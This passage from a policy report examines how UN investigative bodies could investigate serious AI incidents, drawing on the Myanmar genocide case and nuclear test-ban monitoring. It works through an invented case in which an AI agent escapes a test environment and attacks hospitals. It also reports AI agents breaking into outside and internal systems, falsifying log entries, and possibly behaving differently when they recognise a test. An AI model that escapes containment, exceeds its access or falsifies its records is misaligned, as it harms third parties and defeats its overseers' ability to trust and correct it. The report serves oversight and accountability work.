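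Proof was easier to find in the earlier genocide case between Bosnia and Serbia, because an international criminal tribunal had already convicted people for the Srebrenica massacre. No tribunal had convicted anyone for crimes against the Rohingya, so the judges had to decide whether the UN investigators' work, together with the other evidence, could leave them "fully convinced" that Myanmar intended to destroy the group.

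On 19 November 2026 they decided, by nine votes to six, that it could. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic notes in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court had never before found that a state had committed genocide. According to IIMM, the judges gave considerable weight to its witness statements and six of its analytical reports. The mechanism is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but Milanovic also writes that the Court relied mainly on UN fact-finding and investigative bodies.

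The evidence did not prove everything The Gambia alleged. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, reports that the Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and found, by 11 votes to four, that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible. But by 14 votes to one, it rejected the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide, even though the mechanism had supplied a report on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) discusses hate speech in its analysis of intent, so evidence that does not prove one allegation may still be relevant to another.

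The six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment could also reasonably explain what the army did, so genocidal intent was not the only reasonable explanation. Better investigators might not have persuaded them, because on Milanovic's first reading, they thought the UN evidence would not establish genocidal intent even if every fact in it were true.

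The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, change its laws, compensate displaced Rohingya and let them return safely. Myanmar has two years to report on restitution and compensation. Its government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

The judgment binds Myanmar, which no Assembly resolution could do. But Yanghee Lee, a founder of the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar, a group of independent experts, said, "Justice has been decided, but not yet delivered" (Anadolu's *'Justice decided, but not yet delivered'* (2026)). If Myanmar ignores the judgment, the UN Charter allows The Gambia to ask the Security Council to enforce it, but China or Russia could veto that. A veto can therefore block enforcement of a judgment even when it can't stop investigators from collecting evidence.

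### Warrants for Min Aung Hlaing

The judgment repeatedly named Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017, led the coup in 2021 and is now Myanmar's president. But only a criminal court can convict him, and AFP's *'Fuelling hatred'* (2026) explains that this case concerned the state's responsibility, not his personal guilt.

In November 2024 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) asked its judges for a warrant to arrest him. The mechanism's evidence contributed to that request, according to IIMM's *Myanmar Mechanism advances its identification of perpetrators* (2025). The investigation covers only crimes that took place at least partly in Bangladesh or another ICC member state, because Myanmar is not a member.

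The ICC judges have no deadline for ruling on the request for an arrest warrant against Min Aung Hlaing. In March 2026, Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Prosecuting Heads of State for International Crimes* (2026) included a complaint that they were taking unusually long. They had still not ruled by 14 April, when the ICC's spokesperson said that his election as president didn't change the request (DVB's *ICC confirms Min Aung Hlaing presidency grants no immunity from arrest warrant* (2026)). If they issue a warrant, ICC members will have to arrest him when he enters their territory. He could still avoid trial by staying out of those countries, because the ICC does not try people in their absence (Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2024)).

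An Argentine judge acted faster, using the mechanism's evidence in ordering the arrest of Min Aung Hlaing and 24 others in February 2025. Rohingya living in Britain and Bangladesh had filed a complaint in Buenos Aires, and the courts there held that they had to investigate crimes against humanity even without a link to Argentina. The arrest order has not removed Min Aung Hlaing from power.

Koumjian is also looking for cases that are easier to prove. A businessman who sells equipment to Myanmar's army may be guilty of helping it commit war crimes, but prosecutors would have to prove that he knew what he was contributing to. It may be simpler to show that the sale broke sanctions or money-laundering laws. The mechanism has begun discussing such investigations with several countries.

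### What the Assembly can do with a finding

The Assembly can respond to a finding without waiting for a court, most simply by condemning someone. On 2 March 2022, the Assembly voted 141 to five, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine and demand a withdrawal. The vote showed how isolated Russia was, but the Russian army stayed in Ukraine.

The Assembly can also recommend measures to other governments. In June 2021, after the coup in Myanmar, it called on all states to prevent the flow of arms into the country. Russia and China kept supplying the army. In 2023, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar traced some of the army's equipment to companies in Singapore, whose government then investigated. The companies' shipments fell by nearly 90 per cent in a year, while those from companies in Thailand roughly doubled. The specific finding seems to have had more effect than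 the general appeal, but only because Singapore was willing to act on it.

Resolution 76/262, which the Assembly adopted in April 2022 on Liechtenstein's initiative, requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation. The state that cast the veto can speak first to explain it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Assembly held its debate two weeks later, but Russia did not change its position and the panel closed. That October, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN, though they might well have done so without the debate.

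Advisory opinions can have more influence, though they take years. In 2017 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about the Chagos Islands, which the United Kingdom had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. In 2019 the Court said that British rule there was unlawful and should end as rapidly as possible. The United Kingdom replied that the opinion was not binding, but it made the legal position of the United Kingdom and of the military base on the islands harder to defend. The United Kingdom opened negotiations in 2022 and signed a treaty in May 2025 to hand over sovereignty.

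The Assembly could take any of these steps after an AI incident. If the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution on an escaped model, for example, American diplomats would have to explain the veto in public or leave it undefended. An Assembly body's report would help other governments challenge the explanation, especially if it described what failed and who knew about it.

### The missing rule for AI

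The Syria and Myanmar mechanisms collect evidence of acts that were already crimes, for courts that already existed or might later gain jurisdiction. No global treaty sets safety limits for frontier AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no standard for how securely a company must contain a model. The table compares the Myanmar case with the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face.

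| | Genocide in Myanmar | Escaped AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Genocide Convention, which Myanmar ratified in 1956 | No global safety rule; national laws on computer crime, liability and AI |
| Court | International Court of Justice | National courts |
| Who could bring a case | Another state in the Convention | Hugging Face, a prosecutor or a regulator |
| Possible result | Orders to prosecute suspects, restore property and pay compensation | Damages, fines or required safeguards |

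An Assembly body could write an excellent account of the escape, but it would have no international rule against which to judge OpenAI's conduct. It could instead compare that conduct with the company's own safety policy or with common industry practice. But a developer could respond to a critical report by weakening its policy, and common practice may itself be unsafe.

The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice whether a government has a duty to supervise an AI developer whose systems might cause serious harm abroad. States already have a general duty not to let activities on their territory cause significant harm to other states. The Court addressed a similar question in its July 2025 opinion on climate change, which the Assembly had requested 28 months earlier. It said that a state could be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by private companies.

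The judges would probably find some duty of care, but it would be much harder for them to say which tests a developer must run or when a model is too dangerous to train. On climate, they could draw on several treaties and decades of scientific assessments. An AI opinion would therefore be more useful for establishing that governments cannot ignore the risk than for judging a particular laboratory's safeguards.

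### Regulators, courts and customers

For now, a UN finding on AI would have to take effect mainly through national institutions. A regulator with authority over the developer could use it to open an investigation, demand the records that the company had withheld from the UN and impose a penalty under its own AI law. National authorities could also look for easier charges, as Koumjian did. Even where no law covers the safety of AI models, a company may have broken securities law if it told investors its tests were secure while its engineers were warning that they were not.

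A victim could use the report in a civil court. If Hugging Face sued, it would have to show what OpenAI did wrong and how that caused the damage, and the report's independent reconstruction of the escape might save it a lot of work. OpenAI could challenge the investigators' methods, as Myanmar did, and a judge might refuse to admit a UN body's conclusions. Even then, Hugging Face's lawyers could use the report to work out which documents to request and which employees to question.

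Making findings useful in lawsuits has a serious drawback, because developers' lawyers will advise them not to voluntarily hand over records that could lead to a large damages award. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits, although litigants can still use factual material from its investigations. An AI body could ask governments to protect its conclusions in a similar way. Victims would lose some help with their lawsuits, but investigators might learn enough to prevent further incidents.

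Governments could refuse to buy AI systems from a developer that has not answered a serious finding, and as customers they would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The Assembly could set an example by telling the UN Secretariat to do the same. The Secretariat's business would matter little to a frontier developer, while a large defence or health ministry could have real influence. But a ministry that has built its work around one company's models may find switching too expensive.

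Insurers could use a finding to decide what to cover. If investigators showed that one kind of access control had failed in several incidents, an insurer could require a better one or charge more. This would work best on the many businesses that deploy AI agents, because a frontier developer with enough money to bear its own losses could do without the insurance.

Investors sometimes respond to UN findings as well. At the Human Rights Council's request, the UN human rights office published a list in 2020 of 112 companies with business in Israeli settlements. The following year KLP, a large Norwegian pension company, excluded 16 companies from its investments because of their links to settlements. Many of the 16 were on the UN's list. Most of the listed companies carried on as before. Embarrassment can also change a company's behavior directly, as it may have done with Facebook's Myanmar data.

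### The case that naming a violation changes little

A sceptic can point to Myanmar, where UN bodies have spent years documenting crimes without stopping them. In September 2026 Koumjian told the Human Rights Council that serious international crimes there were becoming more frequent and more intense. The International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had broken even the court's 2020 order to preserve evidence.

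Min Aung Hlaing has meanwhile been trying to end Myanmar's isolation. AFP's *Myanmar ex-junta chief set for first Thailand visit as civilian leader* (2026) reported in August that he was about to make his first trip to Thailand since becoming president. AFP's *Myanmar's past and future collide in week of reckoning* (2026) reported that, in the week of the genocide ruling, neighbouring governments were considering their future relations with Myanmar. Syria offers little evidence that findings have power, because armed rebels overthrew Assad.

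Koumjian replies that potential perpetrators need to know someone is collecting evidence, and that leaders who seem untouchable may not stay so. Charles Taylor was president of Liberia when a UN-backed court indicted him, and he later went to prison. His case is a good argument for keeping evidence of war crimes. The claim that collecting evidence deters crimes is much harder to test, because nobody can count the crimes that soldiers decided not to commit.

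Waiting is a poor strategy for AI. The Gambia's case took seven years, and a developer may replace its leading model several times in one year. A judgment on a model no longer in use could compensate a victim, but it would come too late to prevent most of the accidents that similar systems might cause. An AI body would need to publish at least its preliminary findings within weeks, as the UN inspectors did after the Ghouta attack.

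Companies are probably easier to influence than Myanmar's army, because they need customers, investors and the tolerance of their home government. But customers may want the most capable model despite its record, investors may expect large profits, and the government may see the company as vital to competing with a rival country. If none of them acted on a finding, the company could dispute it and carry on.

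## A worked example: investigating a serious AI incident

The hospital attack described here is invented, but the laws and earlier investigations are real. The example assumes that by 2028 the Assembly has created a standing investigative body with 20 staff. Any member state may ask the body to investigate, but it has no power to compel anyone to cooperate.

On 3 March 2028, nineteen hospitals in Portugal, Chile and Kenya lose access to their patient records. Surgeons cancel operations, and ambulances take emergency patients elsewhere. A woman in Kenya dies on the way to a more distant hospital. The hospitals regain access on 7 March.

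The cause, still unknown outside the company, is an AI agent belonging to a developer in California. The developer's staff had told an unreleased model to look for security flaws in a copy of some hospital software, on computers that should have had no internet connection. A setup mistake left them connected, and the agent broke into the live system of a company that hosts records for all 19 hospitals. An engineer noticed on 5 March and shut the agent down. Managers told the US government but not the hospitals, and the US government refuses to work with the UN.

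### From request to inquiry

Kenya asks for an investigation on 9 March, and Portugal and Chile join the request. They supply the outage times, a list of affected computers and copies of the hospitals' logs. The head of the body decides the next day that this is enough to open a case. The United States can object but has no vote on the decision. If the three governments had needed to create a body first, and it had been set up at the pace of the Myanmar mechanism, its investigators would have started work around spring 2029.

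The three governments still have a reason to go to the Assembly. In April, Chile proposes a resolution calling on all governments and companies to share their records of the attack. Chile doesn't ask for extra money in the text, to avoid a budget fight, and the body has a reserve. Suppose the resolution passes by 96 votes to 38, with 41 abstentions, which is enough even if it needs a two-thirds majority. The United States has no duty to comply, but a cautious government elsewhere can now explain its help as a response to the Assembly.

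The head sends two investigators and a security engineer to each country, which uses all six investigators and half of the technical staff. The other three technical specialists stay in Geneva to compare evidence and test models. The body adds two people from its roster of outside experts, a specialist in hospital records and an emergency doctor, to examine why the Kenyan patient died. It excludes anyone who has recently worked for the developer or a competitor.

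### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | Available without the developer's consent? | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' records | Hospitals and their hosting company | Yes | What failed, when, and who suffered |
| Cloud and network logs | Cloud and telecoms companies | Sometimes, through a cooperating state | Where the attack came from and who rented the computers |
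| Published safety reports | Anyone | Yes | Which safeguards the developer said it had |
| Incident reports under national law | Regulators | Only if the regulator may share them | What the developer admitted, and when |
| Whistleblowers | Current and former employees | Yes, at their own legal risk | What managers knew and which rules staff ignored |
| Outside testing of the model | Any tester with access | Only if the model is on the market | What the model can do, but not what it did |
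| Internal logs | Whoever ran the agent, here the developer | No | The agent's instructions, actions and recorded reasoning |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The developer | No, unless it has published them | Nothing alone, but testers could rerun the same model |

The victims' records show that the intruder used the same account at the hosting company to reach every hospital, so one attacker almost certainly caused all the outages. The intruder issued hundreds of commands a minute for two days, which is too fast for a person typing but possible for ordinary criminal software. It also left files in which it planned its next steps in plain English and changed the plan when something failed. An AI agent is the most likely explanation, though criminals could have rented it.

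The investigators need some luck to find out whose agent it was. In this example, the agent had routed its traffic through rented computers in the Netherlands. Dutch police can order the cloud company to preserve its records, but the investigators have to move quickly because many companies delete such logs after weeks or months. The Dutch government can then share the records with the UN, and they show that the developer's account paid for the computers. If the agent had worked directly from the developer's own data centre in the United States, the investigators would have had little more than an internet address. That would not prove the developer was responsible, because an intruder could have hijacked a machine there.

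Satellite images of the data centre would add very little. Analysts can count cooling units, generators and substations to estimate how much power a site can use and roughly how many chips it can run. Infrared images may show whether it is operating. But the images cannot show what the chips are running, and one agent uses a tiny share of a large site's capacity. Images would be more useful if the Assembly later recommended a halt to a very large training run. They could show that a site had gone cold and so had probably stopped, but heat would not prove that the run was continuing, because the site could be doing permitted work.

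### What the developer has to disclose

Governments have begun to require developers to report serious incidents, though none of the laws below requires a report to the UN.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an appropriate authority such as the police |
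| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with yearly revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

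Whether an incident must be reported also depends on how the law defines it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It counts other harm if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. So the duty to report the hospital attack may depend on whether a delay in treatment killed one patient in Kenya.

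The deadline could also be disputed. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. If that was 5 March, when the engineer noticed the intrusion, the report is due by 20 March. The company's lawyers could argue that the period began only when the company learned of the death. A developer may also take a while to notice an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face in July 2026.

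Even a report filed on time would contain little. The California form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not require logs or an explanation of the cause. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report is exempt from California's public records law, and the state may pass it to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The UN is not on that list. California must also publish a yearly summary, starting in 2027, but another law firm, Fisher Phillips, notes that the information will be anonymised. UN investigators would therefore learn from the early 2029 edition only that someone had reported an incident.

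Outsiders can't always tell which companies the California law covers, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. That list has probably grown since.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It also has an obvious reason to act, because Portugal is an EU member. But the developer would argue that the AI Act doesn't cover a research model it never put on the EU market. Even if the Commission obtained the records, its confidentiality rules would probably prevent it from passing them to the UN without a special agreement. The body should negotiate agreements with the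 Commission, California and New York before it needs them.

### Safety reports, employees and outside tests

The investigators can learn from the developer's published safety reports what it claimed to do, such as isolating computers used for dangerous tests. California requires large developers to publish such safety policies and forbids materially false statements about how they follow them, except reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general could therefore take an interest if the Dutch logs don't match the policy.

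But a true statement can still leave out a lot. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had trouble reaching that judgment.

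An employee could fill some of these gaps. Suppose an engineer leaves the company in April, tells the investigators that the test computers should have been offline, and gives them a screenshot of the setup. The screenshot is useful, but it is weak evidence because the investigators can't check it against the original.

The engineer would also be taking a considerable risk. SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with the problem, but it does not mention the UN. The employee must also reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. An incident with one death might not qualify. The body's lawyers should explain this to the engineer before accepting the screenshot, and suggest reporting to the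 attorney general as well.

Meanwhile, the testers in Geneva can buy access to the developer's public models and see whether any of them will attack a simulated hospital, but they cannot test the unreleased one. This was also the main obstacle for outsiders in July 2026, when about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were instances of an internal research model. Similar behaviour in a public model would not show which model caused the incident either. After an incident in its own tests, described below, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar problems in models from several developers.

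### The report without the developer's help

By mid-May the investigators have a draft. It concludes that a single AI agent caused the outages and used computers the developer was paying for. It includes the engineer's account of the open internet connection but says that one unverified source is not enough for a finding. It contains almost nothing about when managers knew.

The developer gets two weeks to respond to the draft. The response may also provide evidence, because a company that wants to correct a damaging mistake will usually have to show proof. If its lawyers reply only that the draft is wrong, the investigators should publish that reply and record that the company provided no documents. They should not treat the refusal as proof of guilt, since the company may be obeying its government.

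It is debatable whether so thin a report is worth $8 million a year. The hospitals would at least learn that this was not an ordinary criminal attack, and the three governments could name the developer in their own legal proceedings. But other developers would not learn which safeguard to fix, though that would have been the most useful finding.

### The same case with a cooperative home state

Suppose that on 12 March the United States agrees to the inquiry, tells the developer that sharing records will not break export rules, and urges it to give the investigators access. Companies have given outsiders this kind of access before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

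The most relevant precedent is the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared 44 days after the period they studied. At that speed, the UN body could publish its account of the hospital attack around 20 April, almost a month before it would have a draft in the uncooperative version.

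However, OpenAI chose the dates and questions. The investigators could not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans for repairs. Similar terms could undermine the hospital inquiry. If the developer ended the period under investigation on 5 March, when it shut the agent down, the investigators could not ask why nobody warned the hospitals during the two days before the hospitals recovered. The UN body should therefore set the scope itself and publish any limits the developer insists on.

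A willing developer may also hand over incomplete records by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models had done, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, it noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no further cases of similar severity.

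To check for missing records, the UN investigators could pick 100 of the intruder's commands at random from the hospitals' logs and look for each in the developer's transcripts. If the transcripts lacked 3 per cent of the commands, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent. So if all 100 turned up, the investigators could be about 95 per cent confident that less than 3 per cent were missing. METR did a similar check with 100 messages that the agents had sent one another, and estimated that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

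This test works only for actions that left traces at the hospitals, so it cannot show whether managers deleted emails. It would, however, help if the AI agents themselves had falsified log entries. METR found small entries falsified by agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed. These cases were experiments and easy to spot, but the company's logs can be wrong even when everyone at the company is honest.

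A UN body would also have to analyse the records. METR had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents running one of OpenAI's models. The same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately false. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 of free computing. A UN body that refuses gifts from developers would have to find that money itself, which would take two fifths of a $1 million yearly budget for computing and storage. The body should use another developer's model for the analysis, or at least check a sample of the results with one.

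### How far the records can explain an agent's behaviour

The UK institute's incident is a good guide to what investigators can learn when they have nearly all the evidence. In July 2026, during a test of how well AI models can hack, some of the models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions across ten of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic had built the model, but the institute held the logs because it had run the agents. It took the institute about a week to establish what had happened.

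Explaining the behaviour took much longer. The institute published its findings on this on 23 October, alongside a separate assessment by the developer (AISI, 2026; Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on weak grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An agent's recorded reasoning is therefore evidence about its behaviour, but not a reliable account of why it acted.

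The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had realised they were being tested. If two expert teams with the same model can't settle this, a UN body should not promise the hospitals a full explanation.

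Deeper access would help investigators. After the Hugging Face attack, METR said that investigating the causes thoroughly would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents (The Decoder). Ideally, investigators would also run experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These experiments could be very expensive, and few developers would want a UN body to examine their training data.

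The table gives a rough estimate of how confident the investigators could be about each finding.

| Finding | Home state refuses | Home state and developer cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| One intruder hit all 19 hospitals | High | High |
| The intruder was an AI agent | Fairly high | Very high |
| The agent belonged to this developer | High with the Dutch logs, low without them | Very high |
| An open internet connection let it out | Low | High |
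| Managers knew on 5 March | Very low | Fairly high, if the scope covers it |
| The delay killed the Kenyan patient | Moderate | Moderate |
| Why the agent attacked real hospitals | Very low | Low to moderate |

Cooperation matters most for findings about the company's own conduct. It doesn't affect findings about the cause of the patient's death, because all the medical evidence is in Kenya.

### Who decides what to publish

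Even a developer that shows investigators everything may not let them publish it. In 2026, METR had about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

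Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that the company had made cuts and whether its own conclusions depended on them, so readers could see where they had to trust METR. Outside testers sometimes have even less control. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

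A UN body would find it harder to ask for that much trust. Readers can judge METR by its earlier work, but governments would look at who voted for the UN body and who pays for it. The body should accept redactions that protect trade secrets or prevent another attack, but not those that only protect the company's reputation. The body and the developer could agree in advance on an outside expert who may read the full text and settle disputes.

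The body also needs to keep its own copy of the unredacted evidence. California requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but that rule does not cover the logs of an attack. If the developer later disputed the report or a Kenyan court asked for the records, a body that had only read them on the company's computers would have no records to produce. At a minimum, it should keep cryptographic hashes of the important files so that it can detect later changes. It would have to secure any copies against theft by the developer's competitors and their governments.

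## Moving from an Assembly body to a treaty or agency

In the hospital example, the investigators could have demanded the logs only if the developer's home state had joined a treaty that gave them that right. The Assembly can adopt a treaty text by majority vote and open it for signature. It did this for the nuclear test ban in 1996 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after negotiators elsewhere had failed to reach consensus. In 2017 a conference that the Assembly had convened did the same for a ban on nuclear weapons. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so the results depended on which states stayed out and how many ratifications each text required.

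### The nuclear test ban

In 1993 the Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus, to draft a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The chair presented a final draft in the summer of 1996. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a doctors' organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, lists the main objections. The draft contained no direct commitment to further disarmament, and it allowed computer simulations and other tests that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so states with advanced weapons could keep improving them. India refused to join the consensus, and the talks ended in August without agreement.

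Australia then took the text to New York. In a letter of 22 August, it asked the Assembly to meet on the treaty from 9 September (UN General Assembly, 1996). On 10 September, 158 states voted in favour, three voted against (India, Bhutan and Libya) and five abstained. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and all five permanent members of the Security Council signed on the first day.

India could no longer block the text, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. Thirty years after the vote, it is still not in force. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The 179 did not include nine of the 44 listed states: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The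 US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The signatories started building the verification system anyway. In November 1996 they set up a Preparatory Commission, whose staff began work in Vienna four months later. They could build on the design of a group of government seismologists, attached to the Geneva forum, that had been planning a global network since 1976. The group had no power to monitor anyone, and for most of its existence nobody was negotiating a test ban. It is probably the best example of a weak technical body preparing the way for a stronger one.

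The network uses four kinds of instrument to detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations and 14 laboratories were certified at the end of 2025, out of 337 planned facilities. The organisation had 325 staff and a budget of $139 million, about 17 times the cost of the small AI body described earlier.

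All signatories can see the data, and within hours of a suspected explosion they receive its location, time, depth and magnitude. The network detected every test that North Korea declared. States that refuse to ratify still take part. In 2025, for example, the organisation certified a station in China and renewed its approval of one in the United States.

The network cannot send inspectors to a site until the treaty is in force. Any member could then request an inspection, and 30 votes on a 51-member council would approve it, with no veto. For now, staff can only rehearse, as they did in Namibia in November 2026 with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It was the first full field exercise since 2014.

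A dispute in 2026 showed why inspections matter. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at its former test site, Lop Nur, on 22 June 2020. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, according to a speech published in August by APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific group on nuclear policy. The alleged test was in the hundreds of tonnes. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, said the network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test (Floyd (2026)). But an explosion could have been too small to identify, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the available data inconclusive. Inspectors might have settled the matter. President Trump has instead threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

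Money is another weakness. By the end of 2025 the organisation had collected 84 per cent of that year's dollar contributions, down from 95 per cent a year earlier. Its members then froze the budget for 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026), the European Union expressed concern about the freeze and urged states in arrears to pay.

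Still, states have conducted only ten rounds of tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 explosions in the previous five decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed, carried out all ten. The treaty isn't the only reason for the decline, since the United States had already stopped testing in 1992 and could simulate explosions on computers. But a government that tests now has to expect nearly every other government to know within hours.

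An AI treaty could set up a preparatory commission, through which states that had signed could pay for shared tests, trained inspectors and secure rooms for examining models while they waited for others to ratify. Nuclear monitoring would be much harder to copy, because countries can detect nuclear explosions and fallout from abroad but can't detect an AI agent ignoring its instructions. An AI commission could monitor almost nothing until the host state or the developer gave it access.

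### Two treaties that did enter into force

The negotiators of the next two treaties avoided the list of 44. Each treaty needed only 50 ratifications, from any states.

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess the risk that weapons they export will contribute to serious abuses, and bans exports they know would be used for genocide or certain other crimes. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at the final UN conference in March 2013. Five days later its sponsors took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. It entered into force in December 2014.

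That vote was a poor guide to which states would join. China abstained in 2013 but became a party in 2020. The United States voted yes and signed, but in 2019 the Trump administration announced it would not ratify. Russia abstained and has not joined. Parties are supposed to report their arms transfers every year, but the treaty has no inspectors to check the reports, and many governments file late or not at all.

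Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban chose from the start not to require consensus. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference that could decide by majority. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one (the Netherlands), with one abstention (Singapore). All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did most of their allies. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and now has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons.

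| | Test ban | Arms Trade Treaty | Nuclear weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 158–3–5 | 154–3–23 | 122–1–1, at a conference |
| Ratifications needed | 44 named states | Any 50 states | Any 50 states |
| In force | No | Since 2014 | Since 2021 |
| Main absentees | United States, China, Russia, India | United States, Russia, India | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Checks on compliance | Global monitoring; no inspections yet | States' own reports | Existing safeguards on nuclear material; no agency yet to verify disarmament |

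States drafting an AI treaty would face the same choice. If the treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, either could keep it out of force indefinitely. If ratification by any 50 states were enough, it could enter into force while most frontier developers remained outside it. Its obligations would then fall mainly on countries that had little to give up, as happened with the nuclear weapons ban.

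Countries without frontier AI developers have an important source of leverage that countries without nuclear weapons lack, because they buy a great deal of AI. The parties to an AI treaty could refuse to buy models from developers that rejected inspection. Similarly, an airline that fails to meet international safety standards can lose access to foreign airports. The threat of refusing to buy would be serious if the European Union, India and Brazil joined the treaty, but fairly weak if only small markets did.

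### The North Korea monitoring team

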